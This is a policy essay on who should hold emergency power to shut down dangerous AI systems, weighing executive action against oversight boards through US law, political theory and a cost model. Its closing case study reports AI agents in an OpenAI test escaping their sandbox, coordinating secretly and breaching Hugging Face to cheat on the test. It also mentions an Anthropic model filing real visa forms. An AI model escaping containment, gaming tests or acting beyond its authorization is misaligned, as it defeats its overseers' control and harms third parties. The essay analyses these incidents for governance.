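# Whether fast AI crises justify executive emergency action over board procedures

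## What has to be decided, and who could decide it

An AI shutdown power is the legal authority to order a company or government agency to restrict or switch off an AI system. It became a political issue in the United States in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked companies, banks and governments. In November, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state legislature would have to act on this recommendation. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar federal power.

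The harder question is who should hold the power to act when an AI system is doing damage and a lawful order could stop it. The cause may be a *loss of control*, which means that the system is acting outside what its developer or operator authorized, in a way they cannot promptly stop. The system is probably a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. One official could decide within the hour, or several people could meet, hear the evidence and vote. Every hour of waiting adds to the harm, but a mistaken order also does harm because customers lose a service they rely on. A government could also use such an order to hurt a company it dislikes.

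### Boards, executives and three arrangements

An *oversight board* is a multi-member body, created by statute, that decides by vote whether a developer or a government project may proceed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, is an example from another field. Before acting, a board must normally follow its *board procedures*: give notice, assemble a quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part), take evidence, vote and issue written reasons. These steps give the affected company a hearing and give a court something to check afterwards, but they take time.

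*Executive emergency action* is an order by a president, minister or department that takes effect at once, without the normal procedure or the board's consent.

A legislature that wants somebody to be able to stop a dangerous system can choose among three arrangements:

- The executive acts over the board. A president, minister or department issues the order, and the board hears about it afterwards.
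- The board keeps its normal procedure. The system keeps running until the members have met and voted, unless the developer stops it voluntarily.
- The board holds a *pre-authorized emergency power*, a power that legislators write into law before a crisis and that specifies who may act, on what trigger, by what measures and for how long. The statute might, say, let the chair alone suspend a model for three days.

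The *trigger* is the stated fact or finding that must exist before anyone can use the power. The *expiry* is the date on which an emergency order lapses unless someone renews it. *Ratification* is a later vote by a board or legislature that the order needs to stay in force. All three guard against *pretext*, which is when an official claims an emergency in order to use the power for another purpose, or keeps the emergency in force after the danger has passed.

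Legislators could give a department's shutdown power the same trigger and expiry as a board's, and require a board or Congress to ratify what the department did. The limits on the power are therefore a separate choice from who holds it, and a fair comparison of a department with a board has to assume the same limits for both.

### Five delays

How much does the choice of decision-maker matter for speed? That depends on where the time goes. The response to any incident contains five delays:

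1. Detection runs from the first harmful act until somebody notices it.
2. Reporting runs from then until the news reaches a person or body with the power to issue an order.
3. Decision runs from the arrival of that news until the order goes out. This is the *decision delay*.
4. Execution runs from the order until the system actually stops.
5. Review runs from the order until somebody other than its author examines whether it should stand.

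Moving the power from a board to a president mainly changes how long the decision takes. If a developer stays silent, the president knows no more than the board would. Engineers need the same time to switch off the servers no matter who signed the order. Review depends somewhat on who decides, since a board that must ratify an order will examine it within a fixed period, whereas a company that objects to an order the president issued alone may have to wait for a court.

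In 2026, much of the delay was in detecting and reporting incidents. After the OpenAI agents' summer attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late. Some were disclosed only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Little harm followed because the department processed none of them, but even a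 president ready to order a shutdown in May would not have known there was an incident to respond to.

As a hypothetical example, suppose detection takes ten days, reporting takes 48 hours and execution takes one hour. A board needs 24 hours to decide and an official needs one. The whole process takes 313 hours with the board and 290 with the official, so the official saves about 7 percent of the total. Now suppose monitoring improves, so that detection and reporting take an hour each. The process then takes 27 hours with the board and four with the official. The official still saves 23 hours, but that is now about 85 percent of the total.

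So better reporting makes the argument over who decides more important, and governments are working on reporting. According to Jefferson Public Radio, California's panel wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from the current limit of 15 days. The panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. This second recommendation is about carrying out a decision, and it suggests that not everyone is confident a shutdown would work.

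### What exists in the United States at the end of 2026

No federal oversight board appears to have power over frontier models. In October, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) listed the federal measures: a voluntary regime for reviewing models before release, a voluntary accord with six companies, a temporary task force and a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act. The review regime dates from an executive order of June 2. Three months later its framework was still not public, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

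The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition regulator, is the closest thing to a board with authority. By statute it has five members. It can investigate a company, adjudicate complaints in-house and ask a court for an injunction. But its job is to police unfair or deceptive business conduct, and developers don't need its permission to train or release a model.

The executive, meanwhile, has already acted without a board, in the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline.

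The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, does involve boards, though of a different kind. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
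- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's own board of directors

The committee's job is to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

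A committee of directors is not an oversight board in the sense defined above. No statute creates it, its members owe their duties to the company, and it has no say over any other developer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A diligent committee might well stop a dangerous model faster than any public body could, because it is closer to the engineers. But if the directors decide to keep the model running, the Accord gives nobody outside the company a way to overrule them.

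Most of this had not happened as of early December. The companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and said they would aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

On October 4 Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the FTC is one of its three vice chairs. It has 120 days to report to the president, until the start of February 2027. Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat" in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), but so far the Force has mostly worked on getting incidents reported. It told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting,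 in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures, as Hoefer reported. In November the members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks.

The Force is also considering whether to recommend a legal duty to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter raises this question. All of this concerns the reporting delay, but no public account of the charter mentions an authority to order a shutdown.

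In September Trump posted that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* contrasted this with calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Elon Musk. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of those calls and said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like a bit of a Trojan horse.

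Taken as a proposal, Trump's statement amounts to executive emergency action with no board, no trigger and no expiry. Its weakness is that it describes one person, and other people will later hold the office. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* makes this objection more generally, arguing that AI laws should work whoever is in power and so should not depend on a cooperative executive. The essay concedes that spreading authority around can slow down a government that is trying to do something good, and that delay is the concern in a fast crisis.

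Congress could change this, though probably not easily. After the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, Wiblin saw signs of possible supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting and for "kill switches" (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need a supermajority of 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him.

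### Who can fire the board

If Congress created an AI oversight board, the board's ability to restrain a president would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss its members. For most of a century, Congress allowed members of many federal commissions to be removed only "for cause", meaning for specified misconduct or neglect. Those members could vote against the president without losing their jobs.

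The Supreme Court largely ended this on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held 6–3 that the statute protecting them was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

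Slaughter had argued that early multi-member agencies had some independence. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that presidents could remove those members at will too. He reasoned that an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", however many members it has, and that the president must be able to fire the people who run it.

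Ordering a private company to shut down its model looks like a very clear case of acting against a private party, so a federal AI board with that power would almost certainly have members whom the president can dismiss at will. Members of a board that only investigated and published findings might be protected from such dismissal, but that board could not stop a model. The opinion distinguishes investigative and informative powers, and according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), it suggests that agencies with more limited functions could face a different analysis. Congress therefore probably cannot create a board that has both a shutdown power and protected members.

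The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the notable exception. Roberts left its status open in *Slaughter*, saying it may follow in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court declined by five votes to four to let Trump remove a Fed governor. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case. Jones Day (2026) adds that the justices left open important questions about how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors keep their protection. An AI board would have no precedent like those early banks. Evidence about how the Fed behaves in a crisis therefore comes from governors with job security that AI board members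 would lack.

Roberts argued that commissioners' loss of protection from being fired is healthy, because voters know whom to blame when one elected person is responsible, whereas commissioners who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. Slaughter argued, in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), that independence lets boards decide on the merits and the facts. Both arguments have some force for ordinary regulation. For a check on emergency powers, however, Slaughter's seems stronger, because the board's task is to tell the president that his emergency is over or never existed, and he can fire the members who are about to tell him.

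A president need not replace the board members he removes. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Vastly Expands Presidential Removal Authority* (2026), the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans, for its five seats when the Court ruled. A president could also leave seats on an AI board empty, and reserving some for the other party would not help if he left those unfilled.

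How much this matters depends on how the statute ends an emergency order. If the order stays in force until the board votes to end it, the president can keep it by firing enough members to prevent a vote. If the order lapses unless the board ratifies it, he needs a quorum of members willing to vote yes, and appointing new members normally requires the Senate's consent. A ratification requirement therefore still has some value after *Slaughter*, provided that the statute sets the quorum high enough that two remaining loyal members cannot form one.

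## The argument for executive speed and the argument against it

If a president can fire the members of an AI board, supporters of executive emergency action can fairly ask what the board adds apart from delay. Their case is much older than AI, and it has four premises:

- No legislature can foresee every crisis, so somebody must be free to act without a rule.
- One person decides faster than several.
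- An AI system can do enormous damage before a board has met.
- Courts and legislatures know less than the executive during an emergency, and should defer to it.

The argument for executive speed also assumes, though supporters rarely say so, that the executive will stop using emergency powers once the danger has passed.

### No legislature can foresee every crisis

The classic argument for executive speed is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke, an English philosopher, wanted legislatures to make the laws and rulers to obey them, but he thought rulers also needed "prerogative", the power to act at their own discretion for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislators cannot anticipate every accident, and that a legislature is not always in session and is usually too large to act quickly. In his example, when one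 house is burning, it may be right to pull down an innocent neighbor's house to stop the fire from spreading, even though the law makes no exception for this.

Shutting down an AI model is quite like pulling down the house next door, because most of the customers who lose the service have done nothing wrong.

But Locke allowed the ruler this discretion only until the legislature could conveniently assemble and provide for the matter. He also denied that the people take anything belonging to the ruler when they later define part of the prerogative by law. So his argument would allow Congress to write a shutdown power with a trigger and an expiry. After the incidents of 2026, it would also be hard to claim that nobody foresaw the need.

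Locke admitted that he had no good answer to who should judge whether a ruler has used prerogative properly. If the legislature meets only when the ruler summons it, there is "no judge on earth" between them, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. Resistance would do little to help a company whose model has been offline for a week. Requiring a board or legislature to ratify emergency action would supply the judge that Locke's scheme lacks.

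The premise holds up only for really novel incidents. Legislators thinking of AI agents that break into companies may write a trigger that doesn't cover a model quietly sabotaging the code it writes for customers. Defining the trigger by the harm instead of the technique can reduce this problem, though probably not eliminate it.

### One person decides faster than several

Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued for a single president instead of an executive council in *The Federalist 70*, one of a series of essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. He wrote that one man typically shows more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any larger group, and that these qualities diminish as the group grows. He added that officials of equal rank quarrel and, worse, that people who disapproved of a plan when consulted feel bound in honor to defeat it. In a critical emergency, this could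 block the government's most important measures.

Hamilton also argued that when a governor shares power with a council, each can blame the other for a bad decision and the public never finds out who was responsible. He said this had already happened with scandalous appointments in New York. After an AI disaster, all five members of a board might likewise claim that they had wanted to act and that their colleagues had held things up. Hamilton also did not think a small council would protect liberty, because a clever leader can easily unite six or twelve people in a common scheme, whereas everyone watches a lone official.

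Hamilton distinguished executives from legislatures. In a legislature, he thought, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", since disagreement there promotes deliberation and checks the excesses of the majority. On the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter*, an order to shut down a company's model is executive, so Hamilton's defense of slow decisions in legislatures would not cover an AI oversight board that issues one.

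However, whether to stop the system tonight is a separate decision from whether it should stay off, for how long, and what the developer must fix before it can return. The second decision looks much more like the kind for which Hamilton wanted deliberation, so one can accept his argument for speed tonight and still want a board vote by the end of the week. His point about blame is also weaker against a board that publishes each member's vote and reasons than against the councils he knew.

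Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, accepts that the executive is faster but doubts that this is always an advantage. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) begins with his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall. Two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and read again. They knew that delay could kill her, but they took the time to check because the wrong blood could kill her too, and people in a hurry make mistakes.

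Holmes was arguing against the claim, common among the Bush administration's lawyers after September 11, 2001, that fighting terrorism required freeing the president from legal rules. He points out that urgency, usually the best argument for discretion, is the main reason to avoid it in the emergency room. Nobody there has time to think, so somebody must have done the thinking beforehand. People under stress freeze, panic or fixate on one danger and miss another, and they hate admitting that they were wrong. A team can also rehearse following a rule, but it can't rehearse using discretion. Holmes cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months of the introduction of a five-step checklist.

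An official who receives an alarm about a runaway model could follow a similar protocol before signing an order. Two people could check in a few minutes whether this model is causing the damage, whether the order names the right version, and whether switching the model off would cut off a hospital.

The first of two good replies is that nurses see the same problem thousands of times, and the question of blood type has one right answer, whereas a government may never have seen anything like the AI incident it faces. Holmes anticipates this reply. He concedes that responders to an unprecedented threat should drop rules that stop them from responding effectively, but says that human error under pressure is not unprecedented. Where nobody can write a direct command in advance, such as "wash your hands", a legislature can still write a rule about how to decide, such as "get a second opinion before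 major surgery".

The other reply is that the nurses' check took perhaps half a minute, whereas a board's notice, quorum, evidence and written reasons can take days or weeks. Emergency-room practice is therefore a good argument not for ordinary board procedures but for a pre-authorized emergency power, whoever holds it, with short rules written and rehearsed in advance.

### An AI system can do its damage before a board meets

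The argument for executive speed has a premise specific to AI, which is that the harm per hour may rise while the board's staff are still trying to assemble a quorum. An AI agent works through the night, and its operator may be running thousands of copies. A password that one copy steals can let the others into the next system.

Speed gives the executive a large advantage only when a crisis gets much worse over several hours or a day. Suppose the harm per hour doubles every ten minutes. A board that needs a day is far too slow, but an official who needs an hour still lets the rate grow to 64 times where it started. Only an automatic cutoff or an engineer on duty would be much use. If the rate doubles every month instead, a board that meets tomorrow loses very little. In every case, delays in detection and reporting come before any response.

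People have also argued for emergency powers based on how fast AI is progressing, rather than how fast an incident unfolds. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* (2023) proposed that the president declare a national emergency over AI. It cited a 5 percent probability from *The Economist* that AI would exterminate humanity, and argued that companies could not pause on their own because of the profit motive.

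Under the proposal, the president would appoint nonvoting directors, paid by the government, to the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their known competitors. The directors could read every internal document about AI development and would report regularly on risks to national security. The president would pass their reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless a review by the secretary of defense found that the directors had identified security concerns that justified renewing it.

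This is a mild emergency measure, and parts of it are sensible. A government director inside the company would probably hear about an incident sooner than an official outside it. But the urgency is doubtful. The New Republic concedes that "godlike" AI may be years away, and compares the situation to 1939, six years before the atomic bomb. Congress had time to pass a law. Holmes complains that advocates of executive power treat a threat as an emergency because it is new, even though it will last for years and leaves ample time for consultation.

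The expiry is also weak, since the president's own appointees would justify renewal and the reviewer is a member of his cabinet. The short article goes from putting observers in boardrooms to suggesting, at the end, that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him, as Lincoln ignored a chief justice's order in 1861.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

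A simple comparison shows when speed is worth having. This is an illustration and all of the numbers are invented. Let

- *q* be the chance that an alarm is real
- *h* be the harm per hour if it is
- *d* be the extra hours the board takes to decide
- *C* be the cost of a wrongful order
- *e_x* and *e_b* be the chances that the executive and the board, respectively, wrongly act on a false alarm.

If the alarm is real, waiting for the board costs *h·d*, so the expected cost of waiting is *q·h·d*. If the alarm is false, which has probability 1−*q*, the executive is more likely than the board to issue a wrongful order, and the expected cost of these extra mistakes is (1−*q*)(*e_x*−*e_b*)·*C*. The executive is the better choice when

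*q·h·d* > (1−*q*)(*e_x*−*e_b*)·*C*

Suppose *q* = 0.2, *h* = $10 million per hour, *d* = 6 hours, *e_x* = 0.5 and *e_b* = 0.2. Waiting then costs an expected 0.2 × 10 × 6 = $12 million. The executive's extra mistakes cost an expected 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 times *C*, the cost of a wrongful order. So the executive is better only if *C* is less than $50 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

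| Assumption | Expected cost of waiting | Executive is better if a wrongful order costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $12m | $50m |
| Board needs only 1 extra hour | $2m | about $8.3m |
| Half of alarms are real | $30m | $200m |
| 1 in 20 alarms is real | $3m | about $10.5m |
| Hourly harm starts at $10m and doubles every hour | $126m | $525m |

The last row puts the AI premise in numbers, and it makes a big difference. The second row does too, because much of the argument for executive speed depends on boards being slow. If a board can decide within an hour of when the president would have, most of the case for the president disappears, even for harm that doubles over time, because it has not yet had time to double.

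The second row, however, assumes the board is as careful in one hour as it was in six. If the board gets its speed by letting the chair act alone, and a chair under pressure is as rash as a president, the extra care is lost and the president is ahead by $2 million at any value of *C*. A fast board needs some way of staying careful, such as the kind of protocol Holmes describes.

The cost of a wrongful order also depends on how long it lasts. If wrongly switching off a model costs its customers $2 million an hour, the loss reaches the base case's $50 million limit after 25 hours. The executive is then the better choice only if somebody reliably lifts wrongful orders within about a day. Quick review and a short expiry strengthen the case for letting an official act first, so supporters of executive speed should favor both.

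The formula assumes that both decision-makers act on every real alarm. But an administration that is close to a developer, or dislikes regulation, might leave a dangerous model running, and its ability to act quickly would then be no help.

It also omits the cost of later abuse, as officials get used to the power or threaten companies with it. One could add an expected cost of abuse per incident, *A*, to the right-hand side. In the base case with a wrongful order costing $20 million, executive action comes out ahead by $7.2 million, so any *A* above that reverses the result. Nobody can estimate *A* with much confidence, but it seems likely to exceed $7.2 million if the power lets a president punish an AI company for its politics.

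### Courts and legislatures should defer

The best-known modern defense of deference is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argue that even when governments make mistakes in emergencies, judges and legislators who try to correct them will probably make matters worse, because the executive has better information and can act quickly and in secret. They also argue that procedures that are worthwhile in normal times can't be justified when delay is dangerous. Holmes quotes their warning that in these conditions "procedural excess can be disastrous". In a later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they added that courts and legislatures respond to a crisis too late to manage it and usually end up giving the executive what it wants. In their view, public opinion and elections restrain presidents more than law does.

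The claim that the executive is better informed is much weaker for AI than for terrorism. The executive runs the intelligence agencies, so it usually knows more than a judge about a terrorist plot, but the people who know most about a malfunctioning model work for its developer. A specialist board with its own inspectors could easily be better informed than the White House. Holmes also argues that secrecy and speed help in carrying out a policy but hinder making one, because judging how serious a new threat is takes self-criticism.

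Courts can sometimes act in time to check emergency action. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A ruling that takes two months would come far too late for an AI incident, but it is quick enough to stop a temporary order from becoming permanent.

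Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, the one later courts have relied on most, held that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had set other procedures for taking private property. So a statute on AI shutdowns would strengthen a president's authority if he followed it and weaken it if he bypassed the statute. The New Republic argued that its plan for government directors would survive *Youngstown* because the plan only gathers intelligence and leaves the companies in private hands. An order to switch off a company's main product without a statute authorizing it would be much closer to the steel case.

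Jackson's opinion also contains the most famous objection to emergency power. He suspected that the framers left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they thought that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". If declaring an emergency gives officials powers they cannot get any other way, officials with ordinary goals will start to describe obstacles as emergencies.

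Jackson's main example was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose constitution let the president suspend basic rights when public safety was in danger. By Jackson's count, governments of every persuasion used this provision more than 250 times in 13 years. Then Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend all those rights, and no one restored them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if they are controlled by someone other than the executive who uses them.

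Locke repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to the people's liberties, because worse successors cite the good princes' actions as precedent. If a president shuts down a model that really is attacking hospitals, a successor can more easily shut down a chatbot that gives unflattering answers about him.

Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergency powers accumulate. They see no mechanism that would cause it, and they note that Americans recovered their civil liberties after past wars. Weimar is an extreme case, and a power to switch off software is much narrower than a power to suspend every basic right.

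France is a less extreme but still worrying example. When its emergency laws were about to expire in 2017, the French parliament made several of them permanent, according to *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative essay on constitutional design. These included restrictions on movement without a warrant and the power to close religious establishments. The emergency formally ended on time, but these powers outlasted it. A defender could reply that an elected parliament debated these measures and chose to keep them, which is how laws are supposed to be made. France's highest administrative court had said that judges must apply the strictest standard to such measures, but they applied a lower one to nearly half of them. This fits Posner and Vermeule's prediction about courts, though it makes their advice to defer seem less reassuring.

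### Evidence from many countries

Individual cases can support either side, so it helps to look at larger samples. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

This is a relative figure. If the yearly risk of decline were normally 4 percent, for example, it would rise to 7 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

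It is also a correlation. An insurgency or an economic collapse might cause both the emergency and the democratic decline. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency because it is convenient, and could have found another way if the constitution had not provided for one. Statistical controls help more with the first problem than the second, since researchers cannot observe what a leader intends. I expect part of the effect to be real, but a narrow power over AI systems should carry less risk than a national state of emergency.

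Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), come closer to testing the value of speed itself. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, supposedly to help governments cope with disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether the amount of advantage these provisions give the executive was related to the number of people who died in natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity.

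If quick executive action saved many lives, disasters should kill fewer people where the executive gets more power. One study found that they killed more, and that the results were also worse where it was easier to declare an emergency. The researchers had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

This does not show that emergency clauses kill people. Countries with weak hospitals and badly built housing may also tend to write constitutions with strong executives, and measures of a disaster's severity are rough. In an earthquake, most victims may die before any official decides anything. Still, this was a fair test of the benefits of executive power, and the data showed none.

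### Making the power end

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, accepts that the executive must sometimes act alone and focuses on limiting how long it can do so. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, would let the executive act alone only for as long as the legislature needs to convene and consider the matter, which is one week if it is in session and two if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need a 60 percent vote, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

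The rising majorities give an ever smaller minority the power to end the emergency. They also help individual legislators, who can support the president in the first frightening weeks and later refuse to extend the emergency again, saying they have already voted for it twice. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use his powers gently. In an article for The American Prospect, Ackerman said he was not committed to the particular numbers.

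Ackerman would give opposition parties the majority on oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, because a president in this position would be tempted to hide embarrassing facts. He opposes a fixed limit on how long an emergency can last. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and one extension of 60, even if the crisis continues, and he thinks officials are more likely to break a law so detached from reality.

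The design would need adjusting to work for AI. Two weeks of unilateral power is far too long if a board can meet the next morning. The rising majorities also lose most of their effect on a small board. With five members, thresholds of 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent require three, three, four and four votes. In the US Senate, where most bills already need 60 votes to end debate, the 60 percent step would add little unless Congress exempted these votes from the usual rules.

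A more serious difficulty is that an AI model comes back on when its shutdown order lapses, whereas ordinary criminal law still applies to terrorists after a terrorism emergency ends. A minority of 21 percent could force the restart even if the model was still dangerous. The ordinary board procedure therefore has to finish before the high thresholds apply, so that a normal decision can replace the emergency order.

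The rising thresholds may also be stricter than AI requires, since Ackerman justified them partly by the plight of innocent people in detention, and an AI shutdown imprisons nobody. *The Priority of Morality*, David Cole's 2004 reply to Ackerman, also starts with detention, specifically the US government's campaign of preventive arrests after September 11.

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes almost the opposite approach. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that it is safer not to create legal emergency powers, because they tend to spread into ordinary law and stay there. He thinks the law should keep its prohibitions, and an official who believes that only breaking the law will prevent a catastrophe should break it openly, admit what she did and let the public decide. The public might approve, for example by having the legislature grant her immunity, or she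 could lose her job or go to prison if it doesn't.

Gross goes beyond Locke, who held that an act that really served the public good was rightful even if it broke the law. Gross treats whether an act was useful and whether it was right as separate questions, and leaves the second to the public. Officials cannot know in advance how the public will judge them, and Gross thinks this uncertainty will deter all but the most necessary violations.

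Ackerman replied that lawlessness can escalate. Officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up the panic that excuses them. The deterrent is also weak for American presidents and their subordinates. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and a president in a second term does not face another election.

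AI adds a practical problem. In Gross's main example, police officers torture a suspect to find a bomb, which they can do themselves. An official who wants to switch off a model usually needs the developer or a data center to do it, and their lawyers will want to know what authority she has. The company may ignore an openly illegal order, or comply only after hours of argument, which defeats the purpose of acting quickly.

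Both writers agree that victims can be compensated. Ackerman would fully compensate innocent people for their time in detention, and Gross says that public approval of an illegal act need not prevent its victims from obtaining compensation. An AI statute could likewise require the department to compensate the developer from its own budget whenever the board declines to ratify an order because the alarm was false. This would give officials a reason to check the alarm before signing, although a department that worried too much about its budget might hesitate when the alarm was real.

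## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the speed of an AI incident

The argument for executive speed depends heavily on the premise that an AI system can do its damage before a board meets. The Hugging Face breach is a good test of this premise because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators have all published detailed accounts. The agents were faster than an ordinary board. But nobody knew they were OpenAI's until a week after the attack ended, and a president would not have known either.

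OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got onto the internet, found one another and attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

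Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the internal model.

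The table combines their findings with the companies' own timelines. All times are UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7, about 21:00 | The first of the test runs that the investigators examined begin |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems for the first time |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
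| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose AI carried it out |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in the company's own network |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
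| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the internal model and its close relatives |

### Where the time went

*Detection* took between a few hours and about two days. The attack first harmed Hugging Face early on Saturday, July 11, but the company has not said exactly when it noticed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, puts it "earlier this week", which suggests Sunday or Monday. The weekend may have delayed detection, since the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

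Reporting took about another week, most of it spent finding out whose agents they were. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack by July 16 but could not name the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, its staff linked the agents to the attack on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them.

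Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company has said when Hugging Face first saw the name or whether anyone recognized it. An investigator with both companies' records might have matched the name to OpenAI's server days earlier. The investigator would have needed the power to demand records, but not the power to shut anything down.

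*Decision* is hard to measure because no public authority is known to have issued an order. On July 19, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. They probably spent much of that time working out what the alert meant, since it did not at first point to the tests.

*Execution* was faster for the tests than for the model. OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by July 20. It reported that work involving the internal model's family had shut down by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the model on July 25, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

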